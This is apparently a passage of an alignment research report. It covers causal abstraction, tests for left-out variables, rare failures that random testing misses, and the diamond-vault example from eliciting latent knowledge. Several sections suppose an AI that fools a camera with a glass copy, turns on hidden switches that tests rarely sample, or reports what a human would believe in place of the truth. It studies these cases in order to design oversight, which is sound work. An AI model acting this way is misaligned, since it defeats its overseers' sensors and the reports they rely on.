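Every hard edit to a neuron can therefore be mapped here, but only under a strong assumption, which fails if neurons also influence each other directly. Like the election model, the high-level model keeps all the low-level background factors. A learning algorithm chooses the factors that summarise the network well, and these may not correspond to anything people have a word for or a preference about.

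### Can a person value a changed equation?

A changed equation can have a value even if people only have preferences about states. We can compute this value by putting the new equation into the human model, working out which states follow, and applying the human utility function U to them. Suppose a person wants the adding circuit to give the correct sum of two random bits. Fixing the ones digit at 1 gives the correct sum only when the bits differ, so the edit has a value of 0.5 through actions. With hard interventions alone, this value was undefined.

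The value through outcomes is also 0.5, and it was already available without the soft counterpart. A soft counterpart that satisfies the commutation condition cannot provide a new value for the same U, but it does add an explanation. A person can understand, test and object to the claim that "the circuit rounds even sums up" without trusting the AI's prediction.

People may also care about the equations themselves. Suppose a proposition is going to win a vote, and someone rigs the count so that it would win however people voted. The rigging changes neither the result nor any group's total, so a utility function on these states gives the same value with or without it. Many people would still object that the count no longer depends on the votes, and value transfer through outcomes misses this objection. A soft counterpart at least describes the change, but to evaluate it a person would need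 a utility function on equations as well as states.

These benefits depend on the new equation being simple enough to understand, which none of the conditions above guarantees. In the three-digit adding network, the total S₂ depends on S₁, which has 19 values, and on w, which has 10. A new equation for S₂ gives one of 28 totals for each of the 190 combinations, so there are 28¹⁹⁰ possible equations, or about 10²⁷⁵. A few have short descriptions, such as "subtract instead of adding, and stop at zero", but most are tables of 190 unrelated numbers. Such a table is a valid counterpart, but a person reading it would learn little beyond a list of outcomes.

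No new equation for S₁ helps with H₁ ← 9.5 either, because the human model has no value between 9 and 10, and a soft intervention can only use values that the variable already has.

### Must a strong abstraction use separate clusters?

The rotated neurons raise a question about Beckers and Halpern's conjecture that every strong τ-abstraction is constructive under minor technical conditions. If the conjecture is true, a human model that handles every human intervention correctly must be built from separate clusters of low-level variables. Wentworth proposed a counterexample in the comments on *Definitions of Causal Abstraction*, which scrambles the order of some variables and lets τ unscramble them. He thought it worked, but could not rule out that another state map would make it constructive.

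A version with two bits is small enough to check by hand. A computer copies two bits into two memory slots. A fifth variable, the crossing, records whether the copies are in order or swapped. The human model has variables for the two bits and their two copies, but not for the slots. τ takes the first copy from slot 1 if the copies are in order and from slot 2 if they are swapped.

| Low-level action | Human counterpart |
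|---|---|
| Set the crossing only | nothing |
| Set the crossing to "straight" and slot 1 to 1 | first copy ← 1 |
| Set the crossing to "crossed" and slot 1 to 1 | second copy ← 1 |
| Set slot 1 to 1 only | none |
| Set both slots to 1 | both copies ← 1 |

The human model is a strong abstraction, because it correctly predicts the result of every mapped action and every human intervention has a low-level version. But it isn't constructive, because both copies depend on the crossing.

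No other τ would make it constructive either. Each copy has to respond to its original, and only the slots respond to anything at the low level, so each copy's cluster would need a slot. The clusters for the two original bits would need at least two of the remaining three variables, so at least one copy would depend on its slot alone. But a slot's content depends on both bits and the crossing, and the cluster for either original would have to leave out at least one of these three.

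Before Wentworth posted his example, a researcher working under Eberhardt had commented that all of their attempts at a counterexample either had loops or were not strong. The two-bit model has no loops, so the conjecture can be true only if the unspecified technical conditions exclude models like it.

Lorenz and Tull define strong abstraction more broadly, with general interventions at the low level and hard ones at the high level. They prove that any abstraction obtained by recoding the low-level variables without losing information, then grouping the recoded variables into clusters, is strong in this sense. Unscrambling the slots and undoing the 20-degree rotation are both such recodings. Under their definition, then, strong abstractions need not be constructive. This does not by itself settle the original conjecture, which allows only hard interventions at the low level and computes ω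 from τ.

Setting slot 1 alone is unmapped because it could change either copy. But the crossing has a definite value in any one context, so setting slot 1 there has the same result as setting one particular copy. As with the forced vote, the action matches a human intervention in each context, even though the copies have no separate clusters.

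## Ten simulated systems: testing the variables an abstraction leaves out

The intervention map ω_τ records every action on a left-out variable as doing nothing, which is correct only if the variable is inert. Often the only way to check this is to change the variable and see what else changes. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) proposes an error score that includes such a test, and compares more than thirty metrics for judging high-level explanations.

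Méloux and colleagues needed systems with a known correct explanation for the comparison, so they simulated ten and matched each by hand with a high-level model that specialists accept. They then made broken versions by changing one of the models, the map between them or the conditions.

| System | Low-level model | High-level model | One of the faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas | 128 interacting particles | gas law for pressure, volume and temperature | particles too dense for the law |
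| Predators and prey | individual animals | equations for the two populations | prey reproduce 1.5 times too fast in the equations |
| Heat in one dimension | 1,000 drifting particles | heat equation | diffusion rate of 0 |
| Heat in two dimensions | vibrating 16 × 16 lattice | heat equation | diffusion rate ten times too high |
| Magnet | atoms with spins | standard lattice model of magnetisation | coupling twice too strong |
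| Transformer network | activations | program that ranks three numbers | reversed ranking |
| Fly embryo genes | gene activity in six cells | a signal in one cell switches on a gene in its neighbours | reversed rule |
| Logic circuit | single wires | addition of two-bit numbers | OR in place of XOR |
| Transistor circuit | voltages | logic gates that add two bits | OR in place of XOR |
| MOS 6502 processor | transistors or gates | gates or machine instructions | one bit of a register stuck at 0 |

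In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a reconstruction of a 3,510-transistor chip nearly identical to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I computer. They failed to recover the chip's meaningful high-level properties, even though they could observe every part.

### The causal abstraction error

Méloux and colleagues assign each low-level variable either to the cluster of one high-level variable or to a single dummy variable, Φ. The dummy has no equation or values of its own and only groups the left-out variables so that a test can act on them.

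The causal abstraction error measures how far apart the two routes of the commutation condition end, averaged over random interventions. The top-down version works as follows:

1. Choose at random how many high-level variables to set, which ones, and their values.
2. Choose at random a low-level action that carries out this intervention, by setting each complete cluster to values that τ translates into the chosen ones.
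3. Run both models and measure the distance d between the results.
4. Repeat, and take the average.

In symbols,

top-down error = E[ d( τ( M_L(c, i) ), M_H( c′, j ) ) ],

where j is the random high-level intervention, i is the random low-level action that carries it out, and c is a random context. The bottom-up version draws i first and uses its counterpart ω(i) as j. Like the earlier error scores, neither version can include unmapped actions.

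Both versions give zero error for the same abstractions, but one can need more draws than the other to expose a fault. When Méloux and colleagues added noise to the gene network, the top-down version reliably detected the fault after 25 to 30 interventions, while the bottom-up version needed more.

The score also reflects how good an approximation is. For a thin gas, the top-down error in predicting pressure was 0.023 for the ideal gas law and 0.014 for the van der Waals equation, which accounts for the particles' size and their attraction to each other. At more than nine times that density, both errors were close to 1.

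### The faithfulness test

In the faithfulness test, a draw can select Φ, which stands for the left-out variables, as well as the ordinary high-level variables. When a draw includes Φ, the procedure sets the chosen clusters as usual and then disturbs every left-out variable. It uses Gaussian noise for continuous variables, a change of −1, 0 or 1 for whole numbers, and a random new value for true-or-false variables. The high-level model receives no extra intervention. If the left-out variables are inert, the translated result stays the same, and any change in it adds to the error.

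This test would expose the wire-cutter hidden in the desk. It disturbs all the left-out variables at once, so a change shows that at least one of them matters but not which one. It also can't detect a harm that τ doesn't record, such as the lamp's stripped insulation.

### Six controlled failures

Méloux and colleagues built six small models to see which metrics detect subtle errors. In each, a wrong explanation matches the system in ordinary observations but fails only under particular interventions.

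| Error in the explanation | Causal abstraction error without the faithfulness test | With the test |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Omits a resource that affects the number of prey | missed | detected |
| 2. Omits a backup path to the output (the "XOR leak") | missed | detected |
| 3. Gives a wrong intermediate value and corrects for it later | detected | detected |
| 4. Treats a side effect as a cause | detected | detected |
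| 5. Is wrong about a state that ordinary inputs never produce | detected | detected |
| 6. Omits a real cause and credits an earlier one | detected | detected |

In the third model, the system computes m = 2x and then z = m + 3. The wrong explanation has m = 3x and z = ⅔m + 3. Both give z = 2x + 3, so no observation of x and z can distinguish them. But if someone sets m to 6, the system gives z = 9 and the wrong explanation predicts z = 7.

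For each model and metric, Méloux and colleagues checked whether the scores of the correct and the wrong explanation differed significantly over 100 runs. No metric based on observed outputs, responses to inputs or information content consistently succeeded. A score based on interchange interventions, which copy activations between runs of a neural network, detected only the fourth and fifth errors. Both versions of the causal abstraction error metric detected all six errors, but without the faithfulness test they missed the two involving left-out variables.

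### The XOR leak

In the second model, the human explanation is a chain X → M → Y of two-valued variables, in which M copies X and Y copies M. The low-level model has two more variables, a and b, which stay at 0 unless something disturbs them. In the valid version they are disconnected from the output, so y = m = x. In the broken version,

y = m ∨ (a ⊕ b),

where ∨ means "or" and a ⊕ b ("exclusive or", XOR) is 1 when exactly one of a and b is 1. The table shows what happens when x is 0.

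| a | b | a ⊕ b | Actual y | Human prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Interventions on X, M and Y leave a and b at 0, so the human model predicts all their effects correctly. Without the faithfulness test, the error is zero no matter how many interventions one tries.

Suppose y = 1 means that a valve opens, and a person assigns utility 1 to a closed valve and 0 to an open one. When x = 0, setting a to 1 has value 0 through outcomes, because the valve opens, but value 1 through actions, because ω_τ maps it to doing nothing.

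Random disturbance easily exposes this leak. If a and b each take a random value, they differ half the time. If m is also 0 half the time, a quarter of the draws expose the leak, and the chance that none of 30 draws exposes it is 0.75³⁰, or about 1 in 5,600.

### How many interventions the test needs

About 30 interventions were enough to detect most of the broken explanations in the benchmark. The simulated gas needed more because its measurements vary more from run to run.

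The fifth controlled failure was another exception. In it, M can be 0, 1, 2 or 3, but ordinary inputs produce only 0 and 2. The correct model outputs 1 when M is at least 2, and the wrong one when M is at least 1, so they disagree only when M is 1. Setting M directly reveals the error. Adding the faithfulness test made detection slower and less reliable, because noise in the left-out variables sometimes pushed the system into states it would not otherwise reach. This raised the correct model's error too and narrowed the gap between the two models' errors.

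Méloux and colleagues describe this as a loss of specificity, because the test gives a higher error to an explanation that is correct by design. But if an AI could cause the same disturbance on purpose, the higher error would be a fair warning.

They also measured how the number of interventions needed to detect an error grows as errors become rarer. They compiled transformers that rank lists of 2 to 15 numbers, and paired each with an explanation that is wrong only when the first number is the smallest. For a list of length ℓ this happens with probability 1/ℓ, and detecting the error 95 percent of the time took about 2.5ℓ interventions. In general, detecting an error that affects a fraction p of cases requires a number of interventions proportional to 1/p, regardless of the size of the network.

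### Variables that the test does not disturb

In most of the ten systems, the faithfulness test had no variables to disturb. Méloux and colleagues say that only the logic circuit and the gene network have variables in Φ, but in their detailed description of the logic circuit they say it has none. In the gene network, the left-out variables appear to be gene levels in two other cells. These are outputs of the single time step that the model covers, so disturbing them should change nothing else. The evidence that the test detects harmful left-out variables therefore comes mainly from the hidden resource and the XOR leak.

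The other systems do have variables that τ ignores, but Méloux and colleagues label them "internal" and keep them out of Φ. These include the power rail and the wires between gates in the transistor circuit, and the position and velocity of every particle in the gas. The exemption makes sense for explaining a working circuit, because its internal wires carry the computation and disturbing them would change the output. But an AI that cut the power would be acting on a variable that the test does not change.

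The systems were also favourable cases because Méloux and colleagues chose ones that each have a clean constructive abstraction, with a separate cluster for every high-level variable. A person's model of an economy may have no such clusters, and there may be no agreed correct version to compare it with.

### A harmful setting that occupies one part in a million

The XOR leak is easy to find because half of the settings of a and b trigger it. Suppose instead that the valve opens only when twenty left-out switches are all on:

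y = m ∨ (a₁ ∧ a₂ ∧ … ∧ a₂₀),

where ∧ means "and". The switches have 2²⁰ settings, just over a million, and one of them is harmful. If the harmful share is one in a million, the probability that 30 random draws include it is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)³⁰ ≈ 0.00003,

or about 1 in 33,000. A 95 percent chance of finding it would take about three million draws. Conversely, 30 draws without a problem rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only harmful shares above about 9.5 percent.

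Even three million draws might not change the verdict, because the score is an average. If each harmful draw has an error of 1, this setting adds one millionth to the average, and an explanation counts as valid on the benchmark if its error is at most 0.10. The definition also allows a worst case in place of the average, but someone then has to find it. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show how much the two can differ. They tested a small part of the language model GPT-2 that supposedly explains how it completes a certain kind of sentence. They replaced the activity in the rest of the model with activity from other inputs. The average divergence from the full model was 5.15, but the largest in a million combinations was 14.64. The worst cases often involved romantic objects such as a necklace.

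An AI that has the equation for the valve doesn't need to pick settings at random. If an open valve helps with its task, it will turn on all twenty switches every time, just as the AI that controlled the room's temperature always chose the one-in-a-million setting.

Planning can have this effect even without intent to evade a test. In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, Aguilar Martín (2026) had a language model write the rules of a chess-like game as code, but left one tiebreak rule out of the model's instructions. That rule decides about 2.5 percent of random games and about half of the games between competent planning programs. In 9 of 20 attempts, the code passed a check against random games, each time because the missing rule had not decided any of them. A planner that relied on this code scored 34.5 percent against one with the full rules, when equal players would score about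 50.

### Searching instead of sampling

Testers can also search for harmful settings. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) reports searches that found catastrophic failures with 198 and 3,100 times fewer samples than random testing. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) use search to estimate probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ with 65,536 runs of a small model. They draw more often from inputs that seem likely to produce the rare output, then reweight the results to correct for this. Random sampling with the same number of runs would almost always miss the rare output, and could not distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from 10⁻²⁰.

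But Wu and Hilton note that this approach probably fails when examples of the rare output are hard to find. The twenty switches are hard to test for anyone who sees only the valve, because it stays shut even with nineteen switches on, so they can't tell whether they are getting closer. A tester with access to the AI's low-level model could look for the setting in the equations, but would have to search them about as well as the AI does.

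For small networks, a proof can replace the search. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, look for small parts of image-recognition networks that reproduce the behaviour of the whole. The usual methods fix the activations outside the part at zero or at their average. Hadad and colleagues instead use verification software to prove that the result stays within a set tolerance across a continuous range of those activations. Only 33 to 63 percent of the parts found by the usual methods met this standard. Finding one that did took about 3 to 90 minutes, compared with less than a second for the usual methods.

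The proof covers every combination of activations that a chosen region of inputs can produce, even one-in-a-million combinations. An AI that writes activations directly into the network could choose combinations that the proof does not cover.

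## A guarded diamond: judging unmapped actions by their outcomes

Value transfer through outcomes uses τ to translate an action's predicted result, so the action needs no human counterpart. Forcing a vote, heating half a room and closing a hidden wire-cutter all got sensible values this way, but each example came with a τ that recorded the right facts. An AI that learns its own world model must also learn τ, which relates that model to human concepts, and it can learn a wrong τ that still gives every action a value.

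### A corridor that turns out to be longer

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) defines an ontological crisis as what happens when an agent replaces its model of the world and its goal is no longer well defined in the new one. For example, an agent that uses classical physics might want to keep a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If it switches to a quantum model, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, it has to translate its goal before it can plan.

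One way to avoid the crisis is to define the goal in terms of sensor readings, which stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about what an agent does to its surroundings, and a sensor reading is only a proxy that the agent may manipulate.

He instead translates the utility function between two models that each have a finite number of hidden states. At every step the agent takes an action, the state changes with certain probabilities, and the agent receives a sensor reading that depends on the new state. A function φ sends each state of the new model to a probability distribution over states of the old one, so φ is a version of τ that can be uncertain. If U is the utility function on old states, a new state s has the value

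value(s) = Σ φ(t | s) · U(t),

where the sum runs over all old states t.

To find φ, de Blanc adds a second function, ψ, which translates from the old model to the new one. He chooses the two functions so that each model can simulate the other as closely as possible. If T_old(x) and T_new(x) are the matrices of transition probabilities under action x, the aim in one direction is

ψ · T_old(x) · φ ≈ T_new(x), for every action x.

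Reading from right to left, we translate a new state into the old model, take the action there and translate the result back. De Blanc also requires the same in the other direction, and requires the two models to agree on sensor readings. He measures each mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, and minimises the sum.

His example is an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right end. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. A simple search gave the translation below, rounded to two decimals. The last column shows what the same φ would do for an agent with a different goal.

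| Square in the new corridor | Square in the old corridor | Value if the goal is the right end | Value if the goal is the second square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | first | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | second | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | second or third, about equally likely | 0 | 0.50 |
| 4 | third | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | fourth | 1 | 0 |

The agent should still go to the right end, as most people would expect.

Unmapped actions cannot arise in de Blanc's framework, because he treats the set of available actions as a fixed property of the agent's body. The action x is therefore the same on both sides of the formula, and the intervention map ω is the identity. For example, a step to the right in one corridor maps to a step to the right in the other. He does not cover agents whose motors change, which he leaves to later work.

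The two ways of transferring values can disagree even when the actions are identical. Suppose the agent is on square 2 of the new corridor and considers stepping right twice. The old model predicts that it will reach the right end, so transferring values through actions gives the plan a value of 1. The agent would actually stop on square 4, one short of the end, so transferring values through outcomes gives 0. De Blanc's method gives the right answer because it uses the better model's prediction.

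To add an unmapped action to his example, suppose the agent gets a new motor that lets it jump into a side room. The room looks exactly like the right end of the corridor, a step to the right leaves the agent where it is, and a step to the left takes it back to square 4. The old model has no jump, so only the left and right steps can help determine φ. The best fit then translates the side room as the right end, and the jump gets the full value of 1. The mistake comes from φ rather than the jump, because a φ that relies on how places look and respond cannot distinguish the goal from a good copy of it.

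### A diamond and a picture of a diamond

In their Alignment Research Center report *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) put the same difficulty at the centre of AI alignment. They imagine a vault full of sensors and actuators that protects a diamond from theft. People can watch the room through a camera but don't know how to operate the actuators, so an AI does it for them. The AI predicts what the camera will show for each sequence of actions. People judge the predicted footage, and the AI carries out a sequence they would rate highly.

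Some sequences are simple, such as closing a door. Many others are too complicated for people to follow, so no one can name their human counterparts, and a hand-made ω is undefined on them. Computing ω_τ wouldn't help, because it treats every setting of the actuators that τ ignores as doing nothing. But people can still judge the predicted result of a sequence they don't understand, and Christiano and colleagues designed the vault around that possibility.

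Suppose a thief is on the way, and U is 1 if the diamond stays in the vault and 0 otherwise. The table compares two versions of τ. One takes the diamond's location from the AI's own variables, and the other records the diamond as safe whenever the camera shows a diamond.

| Action | Human counterpart | Diamond | Camera picture | Value if τ tracks the diamond | Value if τ tracks the picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
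| Do nothing | empty intervention | stolen | empty pedestal | 0 | 0 |
| Lock the door | door ← locked | safe | diamond | 1 | 1 |
| Trap the thief with a complicated sequence | none | safe | diamond | 1 | 1 |
| Let the thief leave and put a glass copy on the pedestal | none | stolen | diamond | 0 | 1 |
| Trap the thief but break the camera | none | safe | black | 1 | 0 |

Both versions give every action a value. If τ tracks the diamond, all five values are right, including those of the three unmapped actions. If τ tracks the picture, the glass copy gets the highest possible value and a successful defence gets the lowest.

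Value transfer through actions does not assign the glass copy a value, and an AI can at least notice that the value is missing. With the wrong τ, value transfer through outcomes assigns the copy a wrong value, and nothing shows that it is wrong. An action that ω_τ wrongly maps to nothing also gets a wrong value, but an AI could discover that error by translating the predicted outcome. When τ is wrong, the error is in the translation itself, so repeating it gives the same wrong answer.

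As with the unevenly heated room, an AI will choose the glass copy every time if it has any reason to prefer it, such as using less energy. More cameras would make this harder, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to depend on people installing sensors faster than an AI learns to fool them.

People's values usually concern things they cannot directly see. *The Pointers Problem*, an Alignment Forum essay, describes an AI that shows someone pictures from two possible worlds and asks which is better. One world contains a genocide that the pictures don't show, so the person rates the two about equally. That rating reflects the pictures rather than the person's values, which depend on hidden variables in their model of the world.

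### Which map does training produce?

Christiano and colleagues propose adding a reporter to the AI's prediction system. The reporter, which in effect computes τ, would be trained to use the system's internal variables to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" A truthful answer would be enough to reject the glass copy, even if nobody understood how the AI had made the switch.

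The intended reporter is a direct translator, which computes each human concept from the AI's variables. For example, a person has a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" or "out of the country", while the AI might have a variable for the contents of each point in space. The translator finds the point that contains the diamond and reports which human category that point belongs to. The reporter could instead be a human simulator, which predicts what a person would believe after seeing the footage and the actions.

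People can train the reporter only on scenes they understand. In those scenes a person's belief is correct, so the direct translator and the human simulator give identical answers and training favours neither. If people mislabel even a few scenes, the simulator fits the labels better because it reproduces their mistakes. Christiano and colleagues consider many ways to favour the translator and look for a counterexample to each.

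| Proposal | Reason for hope | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| One person tampers with the vault and labels the result | The person knows about a trick that observers would miss | A simulator that checks for every trick people could think of still misses one based on physics that nobody knows |
| AI assistants extend human science | People could then recognise more tricks | Ordinary training may find useful facts more cheaply than assistants can explain them |
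| Training penalises complicated reporters | A dictionary of concepts may be simpler than a whole human model | The dictionary grows with the AI's model, while the human model does not |
| Training penalises reporters that use the predicted footage | The AI has to work out where the diamond is before it can predict the picture | If a robber rigs the camera before deciding whether to steal, what people will believe is settled before the truth is |

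These counterexamples show only that a method could fail. Christiano and colleagues look for worst cases because they want a method that still works when AI systems are much more capable than people.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned part of this argument into theorems. They model the AI, the world and the evaluator who rewards the AI's answers in one causal diagram. An answer is honest if it gives the value that the AI considers most probable. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that an AI can learn to predict, every AI that performs optimally under all conditions will simulate the evaluator instead of being honest. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an AI that simulates the evaluator, provided the training method does not distinguish between AIs that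 perform equally well in training.

Friedl and colleagues assume that the AI and the evaluator use the same variables. The correct τ is then trivial, but training still cannot guarantee it. Their second theorem does not show that an honest AI is unlikely, however, and it does not rule out methods that examine an AI's internal workings as well as its answers.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) instead proposes a predictor that represents facts and people's statements about them in different forms. One could then ask it whether the diamond is in the vault without asking what a person would say about it. This approach covers only knowledge that the predictor can put into words.

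### Does a correct map exist?

Training can find a τ that tracks whether the diamond is present only if the AI's variables contain that information. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives conditions under which one agent's hidden variable must be a function of another's. The two agents make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world, and each agent's hidden variables fully explain how those parts are related. Suppose the observables are the camera and a scale under the pedestal, and the person's hidden variable is whether the diamond is there.

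Two conditions make this a natural latent. First, once someone knows whether the diamond is there, the camera must give no further information about the scale. Second, either instrument alone must be enough to determine whether the diamond is there. Wentworth and Lorell prove that the person's variable is then a function of the AI's hidden variables, whatever they are, and that no other kind of variable has this guarantee. One of their examples is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium, which any sizeable chunk of the gas reveals.

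The theorem also holds approximately, which makes it useful in practice but allows the wrong map. Suppose the diamond is there half the time. Each instrument always detects it when it is there, and falsely detects it one time in a million when it isn't. After checking one instrument, a person has only about 0.00001 bits of uncertainty left, compared with one bit for a fair coin toss, so the conditions hold almost perfectly.

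But the theorem allows the AI's hidden variable to be the camera picture. The person's variable is then a function of the picture, up to the same 0.00001 bits, and that function is the τ that accepts the glass copy. The two versions of τ differ only when a fake is present, and fakes are too rare to affect the total. If an AI starts placing fakes on purpose, these probabilities no longer apply. The theorem supports the hope that human concepts can be found in an AI's model, but it doesn't distinguish the concept of a diamond from a very reliable sign of one.

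### Learning values from someone who is mistaken

In the vault example, U was known and τ was uncertain. In practice, an AI often has to infer both from human feedback. Lang and Forré (2025) ask in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* how much an AI can learn about a person's values when that person misunderstands what the AI did.

They assume that a person cares about a list of features. An outcome ξ has a vector of true feature strengths, λ(ξ), and the person assigns each feature a weight. With R for the vector of weights, the outcome's value is the weighted sum

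value of ξ = λ(ξ) · R.

The person sees only an observation o, such as a piece of footage, and forms a belief about the features, ε(o). Their feedback depends on this belief:

feedback on o = ε(o) · R.

Here λ plays the role of τ. λ applies to whole histories, including the actions and every state along the way, so a feature can describe how something came about.

Suppose two features, a diamond in the vault and a glass copy in the vault, have unknown weights r₁ and r₂. The person cannot recognise the copy.

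| Footage | True features | Believed features | Feedback | What the feedback implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond on the pedestal | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | r₁ = 1 |
| Glass copy on the pedestal | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 | r₁ = 1 |
| Empty pedestal | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | nothing |

An AI that took the second row at face value would conclude that r₂ = 1 and that glass copies are as good as diamonds. An AI that knows what the person believed will attribute the feedback to the diamond instead, which leaves it with no evidence about r₂. The weights (1, 0), (1, −5) and (1, 100) all fit the feedback, but they assign values of 0, −5 and 100 to a vault containing only a glass copy.

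Lang and Forré call this leftover freedom the ambiguity. It is the set of all changes in outcome values that can result from changing the weights without changing any of the feedback. In the example, r₂ can change freely, so the ambiguity includes any change in the value of outcomes with a copy.

Their Theorem 2.11 gives a condition under which the ambiguity disappears. It is sufficient that the true features of every possible outcome are a weighted sum of feature vectors that the person has believed in:

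λ(ξ) = z₁ε(o₁) + z₂ε(o₂) + … , for every outcome ξ.

The condition is also necessary if nothing else is known about the weights R. When it holds, the same coefficients z, which may be negative, turn feedback into values.

The table fails this test because no multiple of (1, 0) equals (0, 1), but one more observation can fix this. Suppose the person sees a diamond beside an obvious glass copy, believes (1, 1) and gives feedback of 1. Since (0, 1) = (1, 1) − (1, 0), the value of a vault with only a copy is 1 − 1 = 0. The AI can now reject the hidden copy, even though the person still can't detect it. Lang and Forré make the same point with computer code. If an evaluator overlooks a security flaw, the value of such flaws is undetermined, but a single example in which the evaluator notices one is enough to determine it.

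Modelling the person's beliefs lets the AI treat an outcome they misjudged as one they haven't judged, and better feedback may then supply its value. But the method needs both of the reporters that Christiano and colleagues describe. A human simulator can supply the beliefs ε, but a direct translator has to supply the true features λ. If the AI uses the simulator for both, the hidden copy again gets the features (1, 0) and a value of 1.

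### Translating the AI's features into human ones

Nobody has a complete list of the features a person cares about, so Lang and Forré also ask when an AI can use its own features instead. Let λ′ and ε′ be the true and believed strengths of the AI's features. A linear ontology translation Ψ turns them into the person's features, and it has to work for beliefs as well as for outcomes:

Ψ(λ′(ξ)) = λ(ξ) and Ψ(ε′(o)) = ε(o).

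By their Theorem 3.5, if such a Ψ exists, the AI's features can express any values and feedback that the person's features can. If the AI's features also leave no ambiguity, the existence of Ψ is enough for the AI to infer the correct values without finding out what the person's features are.

Suppose the AI distinguishes mined diamonds, laboratory-grown diamonds and glass copies, while the person distinguishes only diamonds and copies. A suitable translation adds the two kinds of diamond together: Ψ(a, b, c) = (a + b, c). But the AI needs more feedback because it makes finer distinctions. If the person has seen only mined diamonds, with and without a copy beside them, the AI cannot infer the value of a laboratory-grown one, even though the person does not distinguish the two kinds.

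Linearity is also a restriction. Suppose a person wants a pair of earrings and has no use for a single one, while the AI has one feature for each earring. A linear Ψ that gives no credit for either earring alone gives none for both together, so the AI would need another feature for the complete pair. Lang and Forré hope that large pretrained models already represent enough concepts for a linear translation to exist, and cite research that extracts readable features from such models in this way. They have not tested the proposal.

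### The best case for judging outcomes

Given a good τ, people can judge outcomes without following the AI's actions, learning its physics or finding counterparts for its options. In the vault example, they only need to know whether the diamond is still there, a question they already understand.

Christiano and colleagues think that such answers may be enough to use powerful AI safely. They limit their aim to questions that are meaningful to people and have unambiguous answers, which they call narrow elicitation. They accept that people may be unable to ask about some important events. If the world is going well, they argue, whether people are alive, healthy and happy isn't a borderline question. An AI whose plan makes that question hard to answer has already done something wrong, so people can reject the plan without working out an exact value.

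They also sketch a way to judge the distant future. A person judges only what happens to them over the next day or so, and chooses which possible future version of themselves should make later judgements. That future self makes the same kind of choice, and so on, until someone understands the AI's options well enough to evaluate them. They assume that an AI can keep people safe fairly easily while it pursues complicated plans, and that people don't gradually go astray as they hand over the judging from one day to the next.

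Unmapped actions pose no special problem for this proposal, because the AI may use any sequence of actuators as long as the diamond, or the person, is safe afterwards.

### Differences that the state map erases

Even a correct τ discards information. In Lang and Forré's model, two outcomes with the same features have the same value under every set of weights, so no amount of feedback can tell them apart. If the AI traps the thief but leaves an odourless poison in the vault, the diamond is still safe and the outcome scores 1.

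Many such differences eventually affect something that people track. When a guard enters the vault and collapses, even a coarse τ registers the harm, and an AI that predicts far enough ahead will count it. Predicting further ahead doesn't help if the harm never affects a variable in the human model.

Two outcomes can also look alike but come about differently. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a chair that someone secretly replaces with an identical one. An AI that thinks in terms of fundamental fields may have no concept of "the same chair", but it would still be plainly wrong if it said the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it. They therefore want a reporter to distinguish the normal explanation for what people see from the abnormal ones. For example, human-looking figures on a screen might be healthy people, actors, automata or people whose neurons are controlled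 by tiny machines.

Even then they accept some differences. Suppose tiny machines in Bob's brain make him say "7" when someone asks him for a random number. The human explanation is just "randomness", and they accept that answer. But if Bob says that Paris is the capital of France, people assume that he remembers it. If a machine has replaced his memory and produces the answer, reporting that he learned it at school would be wrong. A τ for histories can detect interference only where people have an expectation about the cause.

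### States that fit no human category

Even an inaccurate human concept can have a usable translation. Christiano and colleagues imagine people who believe that miasma, or bad air, causes flu, and an AI that knows about viruses. In the authors' view, if ten guests catch flu after a party, the AI should say that miasma was present, because people use the word to explain a pattern that has something real behind it. If a poisoner used the guest list to choose victims, the AI should say that there was no miasma, even though the pattern looks the same.

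Other states have no natural translation. Suppose the AI burns the diamond and stores the carbon dioxide in a tank inside the vault, from which it can make the diamond again at any time. The question "Is the diamond in the vault?" then has no clear answer, but De Blanc's φ would still give one, because it has to spread each new state over the old ones. If it split the tank evenly between "in the vault" and "gone", the value would be 0.5. Like the 0.5 for the middle of the longer corridor, this number comes from an uncertain translation, not from a person's judgment that the tank is half as good as a diamond.

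Lang and Forré's λ has a similar gap. They assume it assigns feature strengths to every possible history. If the tank counts as neither a diamond nor a glass copy, its features are (0, 0) and it has the same value as an empty pedestal. That value may be much too low for the tank, or much too high for some other strange state.

The mismatch may also go beyond single objects. Christiano and colleagues worry most about an AI whose concepts differ from human ones in a way that has no short description, rather than just being finer or coarser. The model that predicts best might contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond" or "robber". Friedl and colleagues raise the same problem from the AI's side, asking how it could honestly answer a question about a variable that matches nothing in its model.

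Ambiguity can serve as a warning sign only if the AI can recognise it. For that, τ must be undefined for the tank, or at least mark its translation as doubtful, rather than map it to the nearest category. Value transfer through outcomes then leaves actions that lead to the tank without a value, just as value transfer through actions left unmapped actions without one.

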